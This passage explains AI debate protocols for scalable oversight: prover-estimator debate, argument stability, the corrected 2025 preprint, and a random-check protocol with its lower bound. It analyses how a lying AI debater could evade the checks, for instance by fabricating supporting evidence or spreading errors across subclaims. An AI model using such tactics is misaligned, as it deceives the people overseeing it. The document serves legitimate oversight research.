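Nobody can build Bob by following the proof, because the procedure finds each correction by comparing his draws with the correct answers, which are available only with exponential computing power. The finished Bob only replays the chosen corrections, so he doesn't need those answers. The proof therefore shows that a sufficiently small Bob exists, but it doesn't show whether training will find him.

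The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose Bob gives each of ten subclaims 90%, and the flaw is equally likely to be in any of them. If Alice always says that his estimate for the fourth is too high, she earns 0.9 on the tenth of questions where the fourth is false and loses 0.1 on the rest, so her average is zero. She therefore earns a large reward for a false claim on some questions. Her payoff in a single debate is weak evidence about whether her answer was right, although over many debates she gains nothing from lying.

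This average holds only for the distribution of questions Bob's strategy was built for. If a new set of questions had flaws in the fourth subclaim more often, Alice would gain on average against Bob's current strategy without changing her own. Bob would then have to adapt again.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that some reliance on averages is necessary, but they haven't proved it. Li and colleagues have since designed a different protocol for the same class of stable arguments, and its guarantee holds for each individual question.

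## Which true arguments can an honest prover win with?

A protocol that never rewarded anyone would also stop liars from gaining, so the soundness theorem is useful only if Alice can get a higher reward by defending a true claim, even when Bob does everything he can to stop her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she can if she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it.

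### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Stability limits how much errors can grow from one level of an argument to the next. Write *c* for the correct answers to Alice's subclaims, *z* for a set of answers drawn from some joint distribution, and *M* for the aggregator. Alice's decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every joint distribution,

P[*z*ᵢ ≠ *c*ᵢ] ≤ ε for every subclaim *i* implies P[*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*c*)] ≤ ρ × ε.

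The definition limits how often each individual answer is wrong, but not how the errors are correlated. Bob can therefore arrange his doubts in whatever pattern most weakens the conclusion.

The smallest ρ that satisfies this definition is the fractional block sensitivity of the aggregator at the correct answers. The term comes from query complexity, the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask to find an answer. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that changes the conclusion if all their answers flip together. Li and colleagues define fractional block sensitivity by a linear program, which gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*):

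- Maximise the sum of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks.
- No weight may be negative.
- For each subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks that contain *i* may add up to at most 1.

The smallest ρ equals this maximum, *R*. It can't be smaller because Bob can pick a block with probability *w*(*B*)/*R* and say that exactly the answers in that block are wrong. The conclusion is then always wrong, although each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/*R*. ρ doesn't have to be larger than *R* either. For any distribution in which each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, dividing the probability of each sensitive block by ε gives weights that satisfy the program's constraints. These weights add up to at most *R*, so the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *R* × ε.

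If the aggregator is AND and all *q* subclaims are true, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so ρ = *q*.

In a majority vote among nine studies, six of them sound, a sensitive block must include at least two of the six. The six studies can carry a total weight of 6, and each block uses up at least twice its weight, so ρ = 6/2 = 3. In a very large vote with two thirds in favour, a sixth of all votes, or a quarter of those in favour, must change to remove the majority, so ρ = 4.

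| Aggregator and correct answers | Fewest errors that change the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| AND, all *q* true | 1 | *q* |
| AND, some false | all the false ones | 1 |
| Majority, 6 of 9 true | 2 | 3 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority, two thirds of a very large number true | a quarter of the true ones | 4 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 1 | 50 |

In the second row, Alice answers "no" because one of the subclaims is false. Bob can overturn her conclusion only by denying what she says about that subclaim, so he can't spread his doubt across many subclaims. It is therefore much easier for Alice to show that a long chain of reasoning fails, if she knows which step is false, than to show that it is sound.

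For a majority vote over many subclaims, a share *s* of which are true, ρ is *s*/(*s* − ½). It is 3 when 75% are true, 6 at 60%, 11 at 55% and 51 at 51%. ρ depends on how far the evidence is from a tie, so adding more evidence with the same split hardly helps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when people judge the subclaims, since an argument that combines many imprecise judgments shouldn't depend on each one being exactly right. The 2025 version of their paper compares stability to sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

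### Why halving an argument saves nothing

Every problem the theorem covers has at least one decomposition, because Alice can keep halving the record of a computation that checks the answer. In this decomposition, the aggregator is an AND of two subclaims, so ρ and *q* are both 2.

With a million steps and about 20 levels, the full tree has 2²⁰ leaves, and ρ to the power *d* is also 2²⁰, or about a million. Alice's opening reward is about one two-millionth of the final stake, so training would need on the order of a million debates to distinguish honesty from lying. Bob's situation is worse because the bound on his circuit grows with the square of the number of steps, and reading the whole record would take him far less computation.

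Wider splits don't help. If Alice divides the record into ten parts at each level, she needs only six levels, but ρ is then 10, and ten to the sixth power is again a million. As long as every step has to be right, recursion has no advantage here. Doubly-efficient debate handles such a computation much better if both debaters can carry it out, because Bob can then find the wrong step.

Prover-estimator debate saves work only when ρ is smaller than *q*. Alice needs only one decomposition that meets this condition, even if many others are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to steer her towards it, since she loses on average when she uses the fragile ones.

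### The completeness proof

The completeness theorem guarantees Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on any question where her argument meets both conditions. This holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

Alice earns it by answering the main question correctly and using her stable decomposition. In each round, she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, then picks the subclaim where his error is largest. His error on a claim is the distance between his probability and the claim's truth value (0 or 1). Let *e*ₖ be his error on the current claim in round *k*. The stake in that round is *r*ᵏ, where *r* = 1/ρ.

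1. If Bob now told the truth about all the subclaims, the aggregator would return the correct answer and Alice would earn *r*ᵏ × *e*ₖ.
2. Bob can reduce this amount by misstating the subclaims. His largest error among them is *e*ₖ₋₁, because Alice picks that subclaim for the next round. By stability, the aggregator's answer is then wrong with probability at most ρ × *e*ₖ₋₁.
3. Alice therefore earns at least *r*ᵏ × (*e*ₖ − ρ*e*ₖ₋₁) on average. Since *r* × ρ = 1, this equals *r*ᵏ*e*ₖ − *r*ᵏ⁻¹*e*ₖ₋₁.
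4. In the next round she earns at least *r*ᵏ⁻¹*e*ₖ₋₁ − *r*ᵏ⁻²*e*ₖ₋₂. The first term cancels the amount that Bob saved in the round before.

The sum telescopes, meaning that everything cancels except the first and last terms. These are *r*ᵈ × *E*, where *E* is Bob's error on the main claim, and −*e*₀. In the last round the judge rules on the facts, and Alice earns exactly *e*₀, which cancels the last term too. Her opening reward is worth *r*ᵈ⁺¹ × (1 − *E*) on average, so her total is at least

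*r*ᵈ⁺¹ × (1 − *E*) + *r*ᵈ × *E* = *r*ᵈ⁺¹ + (*r*ᵈ − *r*ᵈ⁺¹) × *E*.

When Bob tells the truth throughout, *E* is zero and Alice gets only the opening reward. If ρ is above 1, Bob loses more than that reward by making an error on the main claim, so no strategy gives him a smaller loss than telling the truth.

Suppose ρ = 3 and there are two levels. The opening reward is 1/27, and the stakes are 1/9, 1/3 and 1. Bob assigns a true claim a probability of only 20%, an error of 0.8. If he admits the truth about the first set of subclaims, he loses 0.8 × 1/9, or about 0.089. If he hides the error there and admits it one level down, the error has shrunk to 0.267 but the stake is 1/3, so he again loses about 0.089. If he hides it until the judge rules, the error has shrunk to 0.089 but the stake is 1, so he loses the same amount. Lying only spares him a loss of about 0.030 on the opening reward.

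Bob could also doubt the subclaims more than he needs to. The aggregator's answer would then be further from the truth than his earlier probability, and Alice would lose points in that round for correctly calling that probability too low. But Bob's errors about the subclaims would also be larger, and she would win the points back at a higher stake.

The proof fails if the argument is more fragile than the stakes allow for. Suppose the stakes are still set for ρ = 3, but Alice's argument needs all nine subclaims at both levels, so the real ρ is 9. Bob can spread his error of 0.8 over nine subclaims and then over nine more, leaving an error of only about 0.010 when the judge rules. An honest Alice with a true claim then earns about 0.017 in total. She would have earned 0.037 if Bob had been truthful, so lying cuts his loss by more than half.

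### Alice must know her own subclaims

Alice's strategy in this proof requires her to know the truth about every subclaim, which is the second condition, provability. She needs to know even the subclaims the debate never reaches so that she can tell where Bob's error is largest.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Irving explained that stability would be too easy to obtain without this condition. He pointed to the multilinear extension, an algebraic technique that spreads a single error over almost an entire argument.

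Suppose Alice has a table with a true or false entry for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits. She works with whole numbers modulo 1,009, where 0 follows 1,008. Exactly one polynomial in 20 variables matches the table on every string of zeros and ones and has no variable raised to a power above 1. This polynomial also has a value when the variables are other numbers, such as 17 or 530. Changing one table entry changes the polynomial's value at about 98% of all possible inputs, so a check at a random input would almost certainly expose an error in a single entry.

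The polynomial's value at a typical input depends on every entry in the table. With 200 bits instead of 20, the table has 2²⁰⁰ entries, and neither debater could work out the polynomial's value at even one typical input. Alice's argument would be extremely stable but made up of subclaims that she can't answer, which provability rules out.

This also limits how useful the theorem is for debaters who are honestly unsure. A stable argument can survive Bob's doubts about Alice's subclaims, but the proof doesn't allow for her own mistakes. In the example with nine studies, suppose Bob gives one study a 50% chance of being sound and Alice wrongly bets against it. She loses half of the final stake, which is four and a half times her opening reward. The equilibrium theorem allows the conditions to fail on a small share of questions, but on the rest she has to be right about everything. She probably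 can't meet this condition if her subclaims are about drug trials that may be flawed.

### What the 2025 preprint got wrong

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras released the first version of the paper in June 2025. It defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that, according to the July 2026 text, came from that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

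The 2025 definition used conditional probabilities. If each of Bob's conditional estimates was within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier answers were, the conclusion's probability had to change by less than ρ × ε. The corrected definition instead limits the error in each subclaim's marginal probability.

The two definitions can give very different results. Take a majority vote among nine true subclaims, each with at most a 10% chance of being wrong. If that limit holds whatever the other answers are, the chance that at least five are wrong is less than 0.1%. If it applies only to each subclaim's overall probability, Bob can claim an 18% chance that a randomly chosen five are all wrong. The corrected definition has to allow for this, which gives ρ = 1.8.

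In 2025 the theorem required ρ to be ½, so that errors would shrink as they moved up the tree. In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which Bob should believe the conclusion with 95% probability if he believes each subclaim with 90%. No argument can meet that standard under the corrected definition, because Bob can always say there is a 10% chance that all the subclaims whose failure would overturn the conclusion are wrong together, which makes the conclusion wrong 10% of the time too. The smallest possible ρ is therefore 1 for any aggregator whose answer can change.

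Conditional estimates can also hurt an honest Bob when an argument is obfuscated. In the earlier example, one of ten subclaims is false, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. In one debate out of ten, the first nine answers drawn from his distribution are all "true", so his conditional probability that the tenth subclaim is true is 0%. The tenth subclaim is still true nine times out of ten, because the draws are not evidence about the facts. Under the 2025 rules, the next round started from Bob's 0%, so Alice could pick this subclaim, say his estimate was too low and gain 0.9 of the stake on average. Under the current rules, the next round starts from his marginal probability of 90%, and she gains nothing.

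The correction also lets the stakes grow more slowly. The 2025 rules ignored errors smaller than ε, and the stakes had to grow by a factor of 8/ε per level (80 when ε is 10%) so that one late success could outweigh all of Alice's earlier losses. The current proof tracks Bob's error through every round, so the stakes only need to grow by a factor of ρ.

### Can independent evidence make an argument stable?

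The 2025 preprint also argued that many problems have stable arguments. It used an idea from John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by taking a majority vote over several copies of each part. In the preprint, Alice replaces each human judgment with a majority vote over several pieces of independent evidence. She then builds several copies of each part of the argument, each with fresh evidence, and takes a majority vote over those copies too.

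If five copies vote at each of six levels, every original judgment needs 5⁶, or 15,625, separate pieces of evidence. Each piece must almost always agree with the truth, whatever the other pieces show. For a question of 1,000 bits and an ε of 10%, it must agree at least 99.9975% of the time. An agreement rate of two thirds would also be enough, but it would require many more pieces.

The July 2026 text drops all of this and assumes that Alice has a stable argument. The old construction would no longer provide one. Suppose an argument needs ten judgments to be right, and Alice supports each with a vote among five pieces of evidence. Each vote has a ρ of 5/3, so the total is 16.7, whereas it was only 10 without voting. Voting protects Alice against independent errors, but Bob can claim that the pieces supporting one judgment fail together, even if they are in fact independent.

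In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out another weakness in the construction. A judge can't establish that pieces of evidence are independent just by examining each one. If they aren't, a vote over the evidence may give a different answer from the original question, and a debate that worked perfectly would then reward the wrong answer. Stability had been needed only for usefulness, but relying on independence to obtain stability made safety depend on independence too.

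A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calculates how serious this could be. If all the pieces of evidence rely on one flawed source, each piece is wrong as rarely as before, but they all fail together when the source fails, so adding more doesn't help. Even if the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of only 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. The author says that nobody who works on debate had checked the note, but the limit of 100 follows from the standard formula for the variance of an average.

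### Does the protocol solve the original problem?

Barnes praised the technical work in the 2025 paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* but called the title a bit misleading and thought it would change in the next version. The 2026 text has the same title, although in it Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only to mitigate obfuscation.

Jacob Pfau, who wrote the 2025 safety case sketch with Irving and others, asked her why the result shouldn't change people's minds. Perhaps she had already understood that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. If so, the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. Or perhaps she thought that proving that a small enough Bob exists was too weak a result to matter in practice.

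Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem, because she and Christiano had asked in 2020 how to tell some honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Her main point was that the new protocol doesn't solve their 2020 examples.

The primality example shows what she meant. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a 617-digit number is prime, and argues that it has no factor in any of a series of intervals. She knows from the Miller-Rabin test that the number is prime, so she can answer every subclaim correctly. But the conclusion holds only if every interval is free of factors, and after about a thousand halvings her opening reward is roughly 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the final stake. If she makes the same argument about RSA-2048, which isn't prime, her reward is zero. No amount of training could detect so small a difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this, and write that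 the protocol has to reject fragile arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment, and he and Brown-Cohen had already written in their post that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. So the disagreement is mostly about how much progress the soundness result represents. Barnes is right that the protocol doesn't help with the 2020 examples. But a judge who ignored suspicious arguments to stay safe would first have to recognise them, and would probably reject many long arguments that are in fact robust. Prover-estimator debate doesn't require the judge to tell which arguments are suspicious, and it can reward a long argument whose subclaims neither the judge nor Bob could check, if the argument is stable and Alice knows the answers.

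### True claims without stable arguments

When another commenter asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes named any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She was discussing the 2025 definition, which excluded these arguments. The corrected definition admits them with a large ρ, but the reward for honesty then becomes too small to train on, so the correction makes little practical difference.

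Mathematical proofs may be the easiest of these cases. If Alice writes her proof in Lean, a computer can verify each step, so no person has to. The judge would still need to know that the formal statement means the same as the original question, but that is usually much easier to judge than the proof.

Lean can't help when the steps of a long argument are human judgments. For example, a claim that a large program has no security holes depends on every part of the program, and some parts may be safe only if people use them as intended. Close calls are also difficult. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, Alice is right that most of them do, but she can't defend this by counting papers. She would have to look for another argument with a wider margin.

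Barnes added that an argument also has to be compact, which trades off against stability. Alice can often make an argument more robust by adding evidence, but this makes the tree larger. Barnes thinks what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which debater is lying as it explores the tree.

Nobody has measured how often true claims have suitable arguments. Pfau considered measuring this a priority and proposed a test using questions such as whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge couldn't settle the question by checking the mathematics. The honest debater would have to argue that one proof is more natural or clearer than another, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look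 like.

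## Can honesty be the best strategy on every single question?

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when random checks would expose it if it were wrong. In 2026, Li and colleagues built this condition into the rules of a debate. One debater, Alice, may use only arguments that random checks can expose if they are wrong, and the other, Bob, makes the checks. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaim is false, and he never says how likely any subclaim is to be true.

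All four researchers also worked on the July 2026 text about prover-estimator debate, in which Bob can keep a liar's reward low only on average over many questions. Their new protocol covers the same class of problems and works on each question separately.

### The rules

Before the debate, the developers fix the aggregator, the number of levels *d* and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be to errors. Alice answers the main question. Each round then has four steps:

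1. Alice breaks the current claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each one is true.
2. If the aggregator, applied to her answers, doesn't return the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the aggregator at her answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with odds that come from the same calculation. The next round is about this subclaim and Alice's answer to it.

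After *d* rounds, the judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if the ruling matches her answer, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Bob can do the calculation in step 3 without knowing anything about the subject, because it uses only the aggregator and Alice's written answers. The stability condition for prover-estimator debate, however, concerns the correct answers, which Bob may not know.

### How Bob sets the odds

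Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that an argument's sensitive blocks (sets of answers that overturn the conclusion if they all flip) can carry. Bob solves the dual of that problem, which places weights on the subclaims instead. He looks for weights *t*₁, …, *t*_*q* that meet these conditions:

- Minimise the sum *t*₁ + … + *t*_*q*.
- No weight may be negative.
- In every sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims must add up to at least 1.

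He then draws subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/(*t*₁ + … + *t*_*q*).

Suppose Alice claims that most of nine studies are sound and names six as sound, but only four of the nine are. At least two of her six answers are then lies. Any two of the six form a sensitive block, so the weights of every pair must add up to at least 1. The solution with the smallest total weight gives each of the six a weight of ½ and the other three a weight of 0. The total is 3, so Bob draws each of the six with probability 1/6. He has at least a one in three chance of drawing a lie, although he knows nothing about the studies.

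The two problems have the same solution value, which is why one calculation gives both the sensitivity and the odds. Let *w*(*B*) be the weight on block *B* in the original problem. Since the *t*ᵢ in each block add up to at least 1, the sum of all the *w*(*B*) is at most

Σ_*B* *w*(*B*) × Σ_{*i* in *B*} *t*ᵢ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ × Σ_{*B* containing *i*} *w*(*B*) ≤ Σᵢ *t*ᵢ.

The last step holds because the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. So the total block weight can never exceed the total subclaim weight. With six studies there are 15 pairs, and a weight of 1/5 on each pair also gives a total of 3. Since the two totals are equal, neither can be improved, and the sensitivity is exactly 3. Strong duality, a standard theorem on linear programs, guarantees that the largest total block weight equals the smallest total subclaim weight.

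These ideas are older than AI debate. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, call Bob's weights a fractional certificate. An ordinary certificate is a set of answers that settles the conclusion, such as five sound studies out of the nine. The fractional certificate has a total weight of only 3 because it doesn't settle the conclusion with certainty. Aaronson, in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, had earlier analysed this kind of checking as a game in which one player chooses a position to check and the other chooses where the errors are. In the example, a liar hides her two lies best by choosing the pair at random, so that each of the six studies is a lie one time in three. Bob searches best by drawing each of the six equally often, which finds a lie one time in three.

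The odds of checking each subclaim are uneven when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose Alice's claim also requires that all nine studies used a genuine dataset. The conclusion fails if this subclaim alone is false, so it needs a weight of 1, while the six sound studies still need ½ each, for a total of 4. Bob therefore checks the dataset with probability 1/4 and each study with probability 1/8. This gives him a 1/4 chance of finding an error if either the dataset is fake or two studies are unsound. If he checked all seven subclaims with equal probability, he would catch a fake dataset only 1/7 of the time.

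### Claiming a wider margin doesn't help

Alice chooses the answers at which Bob measures sensitivity, so she might try to make a false argument look robust by exaggerating. But each exaggeration is another lie for Bob to draw. If only four of the nine studies are sound, her options are:

| Studies Alice calls sound | Lies among them | Sensitivity | Result with a limit of ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
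| 5 | 1 | 5 | She loses at once |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Bob draws a lie 33% of the time |
| 7 | 3 | 2.33 | Bob draws a lie 43% of the time |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | Bob draws a lie 50% of the time |
| 9 | 5 | 1.8 | Bob draws a lie 56% of the time |

If Alice tells as few lies as she can, Bob's chance of drawing a lie is 1 divided by the sensitivity in each row that passes the check. She does best with the smallest margin the rules allow.

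If Bob's opponent claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, changing any one of those 50 could overturn the majority, so the sensitivity is 50. Bob can object at once and prove his objection by listing the 50 papers as sensitive blocks. Anyone can check this by counting, so a dishonest Bob can't win with a false objection.

The same check stops the earlier argument that RSA-2048 is prime because none of *q* intervals contains a factor. A single false subclaim would overturn that argument, so its sensitivity is *q*, and Alice loses if ρ is smaller than *q*. Bob doesn't need to know which interval contains a factor, or even that the number isn't prime.

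### The chance of catching a lie

The main theorem is that if Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, she loses a single run of the debate with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever she does. The proof goes through the debate one level at a time, from the top down.

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer to the current claim and has passed both checks. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly.

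1. *B* can't be empty. If all her answers were right, the aggregator would return the right answer to the current claim, and she would have failed the check in step 2 of the rules.
2. *B* is a sensitive block. If every answer in it flipped, all the answers would be right, and the aggregator's output would change from the wrong answer to the right one.
3. Bob's weights on *B* therefore add up to at least 1. His weights on all the subclaims together add up to at most ρ, because Alice passed the sensitivity check.
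4. He therefore draws a subclaim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice begins the next round by defending another wrong answer.

This holds at every level, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so unless Alice has already lost, she is still defending a wrong answer at the bottom level with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, and the judge then rules against her. The proof holds however much computing power Alice has, but she must commit to her answers before Bob makes his draw.

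With ρ = 3 and four levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/3⁴, or 1 in 81. Counting leaves in the example with nine studies confirms this, if every claim in the tree has the same structure. Alice calls six of nine subclaims true at each level, so Bob can reach 6⁴, or 1,296, leaves. Each false claim rests on at least two lies, so at least 2⁴, or 16, of these leaves are false, which is 1/81 of the total.

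A liar can therefore still win 80 of every 81 runs, or about 98.8%, while an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins all of them. If developers train on single runs, honesty may improve Alice's win rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

Developers can catch the lie more reliably by repeating the debate on the same question and rejecting Alice's answer if she loses even once. The probability that she survives *k* runs is at most (80/81)^*k*, which falls below 1% at 371 runs. The full tree, with width nine and four levels, has 6,561 leaves. The difference grows quickly with depth. At ten levels, the full tree has about 3.5 billion leaves, while about 272,000 runs are enough for the same 99% chance of catching her, though that is still far too many human rulings for one question.

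Alice saves less work than the judge does. If she keeps the same argument throughout the 371 runs, she has to break down about 220 claims on average, compared with 820 in the full tree. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate would need only one ruling on the same tree, but the debaters would have to work through all of it.

Debates need so many rulings because the debaters have limited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how much of a debate the judge has to inspect when the debaters have unlimited power. Proving that the judge needs more than log *n* + 6 queries (about 26 for a million-bit input) for some polynomial-time problem with *n*-bit inputs would improve on the best known lower bounds on circuit size.

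### What an honest Alice needs

The completeness theorem assumes that a question has a tree of subclaims whose sensitivity is at most ρ at every step, and that Alice can produce the tree and answer every subclaim in it. She then wins every run, whichever subclaims Bob picks, because she passes both checks and the judge agrees with her at the bottom of the tree.

In one run with *q* = 9 subclaims per claim and *d* = 4 levels, she breaks down only four claims and answers 36 subclaims. In general, her time is proportional to *d* × (*T*_D + *qT*), where *T*_D is the time she needs to break down one claim and *T* is the time she needs to answer one subclaim.

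But Alice must answer the subclaims almost perfectly. A robust conclusion can still be true when a few of her answers are wrong, but she loses if Bob happens to draw one of them. Suppose she is right about every claim above the bottom level but wrong about a random 1% of the claims that the judge might rule on. She loses about 1% of runs even though her main answer is true, which is close to the 1.2% that a careful liar might lose. Over 371 runs, she has a 98% chance of losing at least once. For a 90% chance of losing none of them, she can be wrong about only one such claim in about 3,500.

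Developers could tolerate a few losses instead of rejecting Alice after one. They would then have to detect a difference of about one percentage point between an honest Alice who makes mistakes and a liar who makes the same mistakes, which would take many more runs.

### How the guarantees compare

In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice with a stable argument already has a guarantee on each question, while Bob's guarantee holds only on average. In the earlier example with one false subclaim among ten, Alice gained nothing on average by always betting against the fourth, but she earned a large reward whenever the fourth was false.

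Suppose Alice makes the same argument under the new rules, with ρ set to 10 so that she passes the sensitivity check. Bob draws each subclaim one time in ten. If there is only one level, he catches her in a tenth of runs on every question, because his draw doesn't depend on where the false subclaim is. The randomness in his guarantee now comes from his own draws, so the guarantee holds even if the kinds of questions asked change.

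A guarantee that honesty is the best strategy on every question matters most for rare lies. A model that lies on one question in a million hardly changes its average reward, so a guarantee about the average may do little to discourage the lie. Under the new protocol, developers who care about that one question can run the debate on it hundreds of times.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
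|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities that Alice can't beat | Object, or draw a subclaim at random |
| Where Bob's guarantee holds | On average over questions | On every question |
| Bob's strategy | Adapted to a particular Alice | The same for every Alice |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice committing first | Dominant strategies |
| Cost of each extra level | Bound on Bob's computation grows by ρ² | Number of runs grows by ρ |

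The two protocols differ greatly in how much computation they require. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on Bob's circuit can fall below the size of the full tree only if ρ is less than the square root of *q*. In the new protocol, ρ only has to be less than *q*, at least when the tree is deep. The new protocol therefore saves work on a majority vote with six of nine studies in favour, while prover-estimator debate does not.

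The new protocol can also handle much wider trees. For a majority vote over 99 true subclaims, the earlier bound contained a factor of more than 10⁸⁹. The sensitivity of this vote is 1.98, so 276 runs give a 99% chance of catching a lie in a tree with six levels and nearly a trillion leaves. Bob still has to solve his linear program, and *q* subclaims can have up to 2^*q* − 1 sensitive blocks, or 511 for nine subclaims. In a majority vote, he can ignore most of the blocks because subclaims with the same answer are interchangeable.

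### Is Bob's random draw really dominant?

A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the opponent does. When Alice has a suitable argument, honesty is dominant because she wins every run with it, and no other strategy could do better.

Bob's random draw isn't always his best reply to Alice. Suppose she always lies about the same two of her six studies. Bob would catch her every time at that level if he always picked one of those two, but a random draw finds a lie only a third of the time. The draw's guarantee, however, doesn't depend on her strategy. With enough repeated runs, it almost certainly catches a false claim, so Bob would gain little from knowing her strategy.

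Developers may therefore prefer not to train Bob. If he learned to exploit one of Alice's habits, he could lose his guarantee when she changed it. An ordinary program can calculate the weights and make the draw instead, so Alice faces an opponent whose behaviour never changes.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without a second AI system because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of which is truthful. In one of their methods, a verifier spot-checks the human judgments in a computation whose result would stay the same if a small share of those judgments were wrong. Li and colleagues describe this condition, applied to a single step of an argument, as the special case of their own condition in which every subclaim has equal weight. The method would work well for the nine studies but not for the version in which everything depends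 on one dataset. Chen and colleagues also need an explicit description of the whole computation before they start, whereas Alice can break down claims as the debate reaches them.

An AI system in Bob's place could still be useful when it knows where the flaw is. An honest Alice wins whichever subclaim Bob picks, so developers could let him choose in half of the runs and pick one at random in the rest. He would keep at least half of the guaranteed chance of catching a lie, and he could often win much sooner.

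### The arguments it still can't reward

The new protocol doesn't make debate work for any new class of problems. Alice still needs an argument in which a few errors can't change the conclusion, and she still has to know the answers to her own subclaims. Everyone must also agree on an aggregator in advance, and people must be able to see that the subclaims settle the claim. Long proofs in which every step has to be right are still unsuitable.

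Close cases are a particular problem because the limit on sensitivity is absolute. With 99 papers and ρ = 4, Alice passes the check only if she says that at least 66 support her. Suppose 60 do. Her claim that most papers support her is true, but she loses immediately if she reports the number honestly.

Alice does better by lying about the evidence. If the judge can check any single paper, she can name the 60 real supporters and six false ones, and Bob draws a false one only 9% of the time. If she denied that a majority supports the claim, she would have to lie about at least 27 papers to pass the check, and Bob would draw a lie 41% of the time. In this case, Alice still does better by giving the right answer to the main question, but she also gains by inventing support for it. Honesty about every subclaim is the best strategy only when the honest argument is within the limit.

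Developers can raise ρ to admit closer calls, but this makes lies harder to catch. To accept an honest report of 60 papers, they would need a ρ of about 5.5. With four levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie would then fall from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 900.

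## Can any protocol do better with the same human judgments?

Li and colleagues' protocol must run on the order of ρ^*d* times to catch a lie reliably. In the same paper, they proved that no protocol can do much better on the same argument tree if it can learn about the judge only by asking questions.

The proof covers argument trees with *d* levels in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers. Li and colleagues are generous to the judge's side. Bob is honest and helps the judge, so they treat the two as a single checker. This checker sees the whole tree from the start, can talk to Alice as much as it likes, and can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers. Suppose it asks at most *m* questions about leaves. Then some other set of rulings would reverse the conclusion, and yet

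|P[checker accepts with the original rulings] − P[checker accepts with the other rulings]| ≤ *m*/ρ^*d*.

A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions. For trees in which every claim depends on a six-to-three majority of nine subclaims (ρ = 3), 99% reliability requires:

| Levels | Minimum for any checker | Runs of Li and colleagues' protocol | Leaves in the full tree |
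|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 371 | 6,561 |
| 6 | 715 | 3,355 | 531,441 |
| 10 | about 58,000 | about 272,000 | 3.5 billion |

The protocol uses four to five times the minimum number of human judgments. A better protocol might need only the minimum, but that number would still triple with each extra level.

### How a few false leaves stay hidden

A tree with two levels shows why the bound holds. Suppose a claim is true because six of its nine subclaims are true, and each of those six is true because six of its own nine leaves are true. The claim then has 36 true leaves behind it. In a second world, the judge would reject four of the 36, two under each of two subclaims. Both subclaims lose their majority, so only four of the nine subclaims are true and the main claim is false. Alice can still defend it with the same words she would use in the first world.

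The checker sees a difference only if it asks about one of those four leaves. Suppose we choose the four at random, by picking two of the six subclaims and then two of the six leaves under each. Any particular leaf has a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance of being chosen, so *m* questions find one of the four with an average probability of at most *m*/9. For at least one set of four, the probability must therefore be at most *m*/9. If those four are false, the checker will usually see only what it would see if the claim were true.

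The general proof picks the false leaves using the weights on sensitive blocks that define fractional block sensitivity. At each level, these weights give any one subclaim at most a 1/ρ chance of being false, so over *d* levels any one leaf has at most a 1/ρ^*d* chance of being false. Li and colleagues note that earlier work by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan on nested functions leads to a bound of the same size. In Li and colleagues' version, the checker can also see the tree and question Alice.

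### What the bound assumes

The leaves must all be different questions, because if Alice supports a claim with a thousand subclaims that all reduce to the same question, one human judgment settles them all, however sensitive the tree looks.

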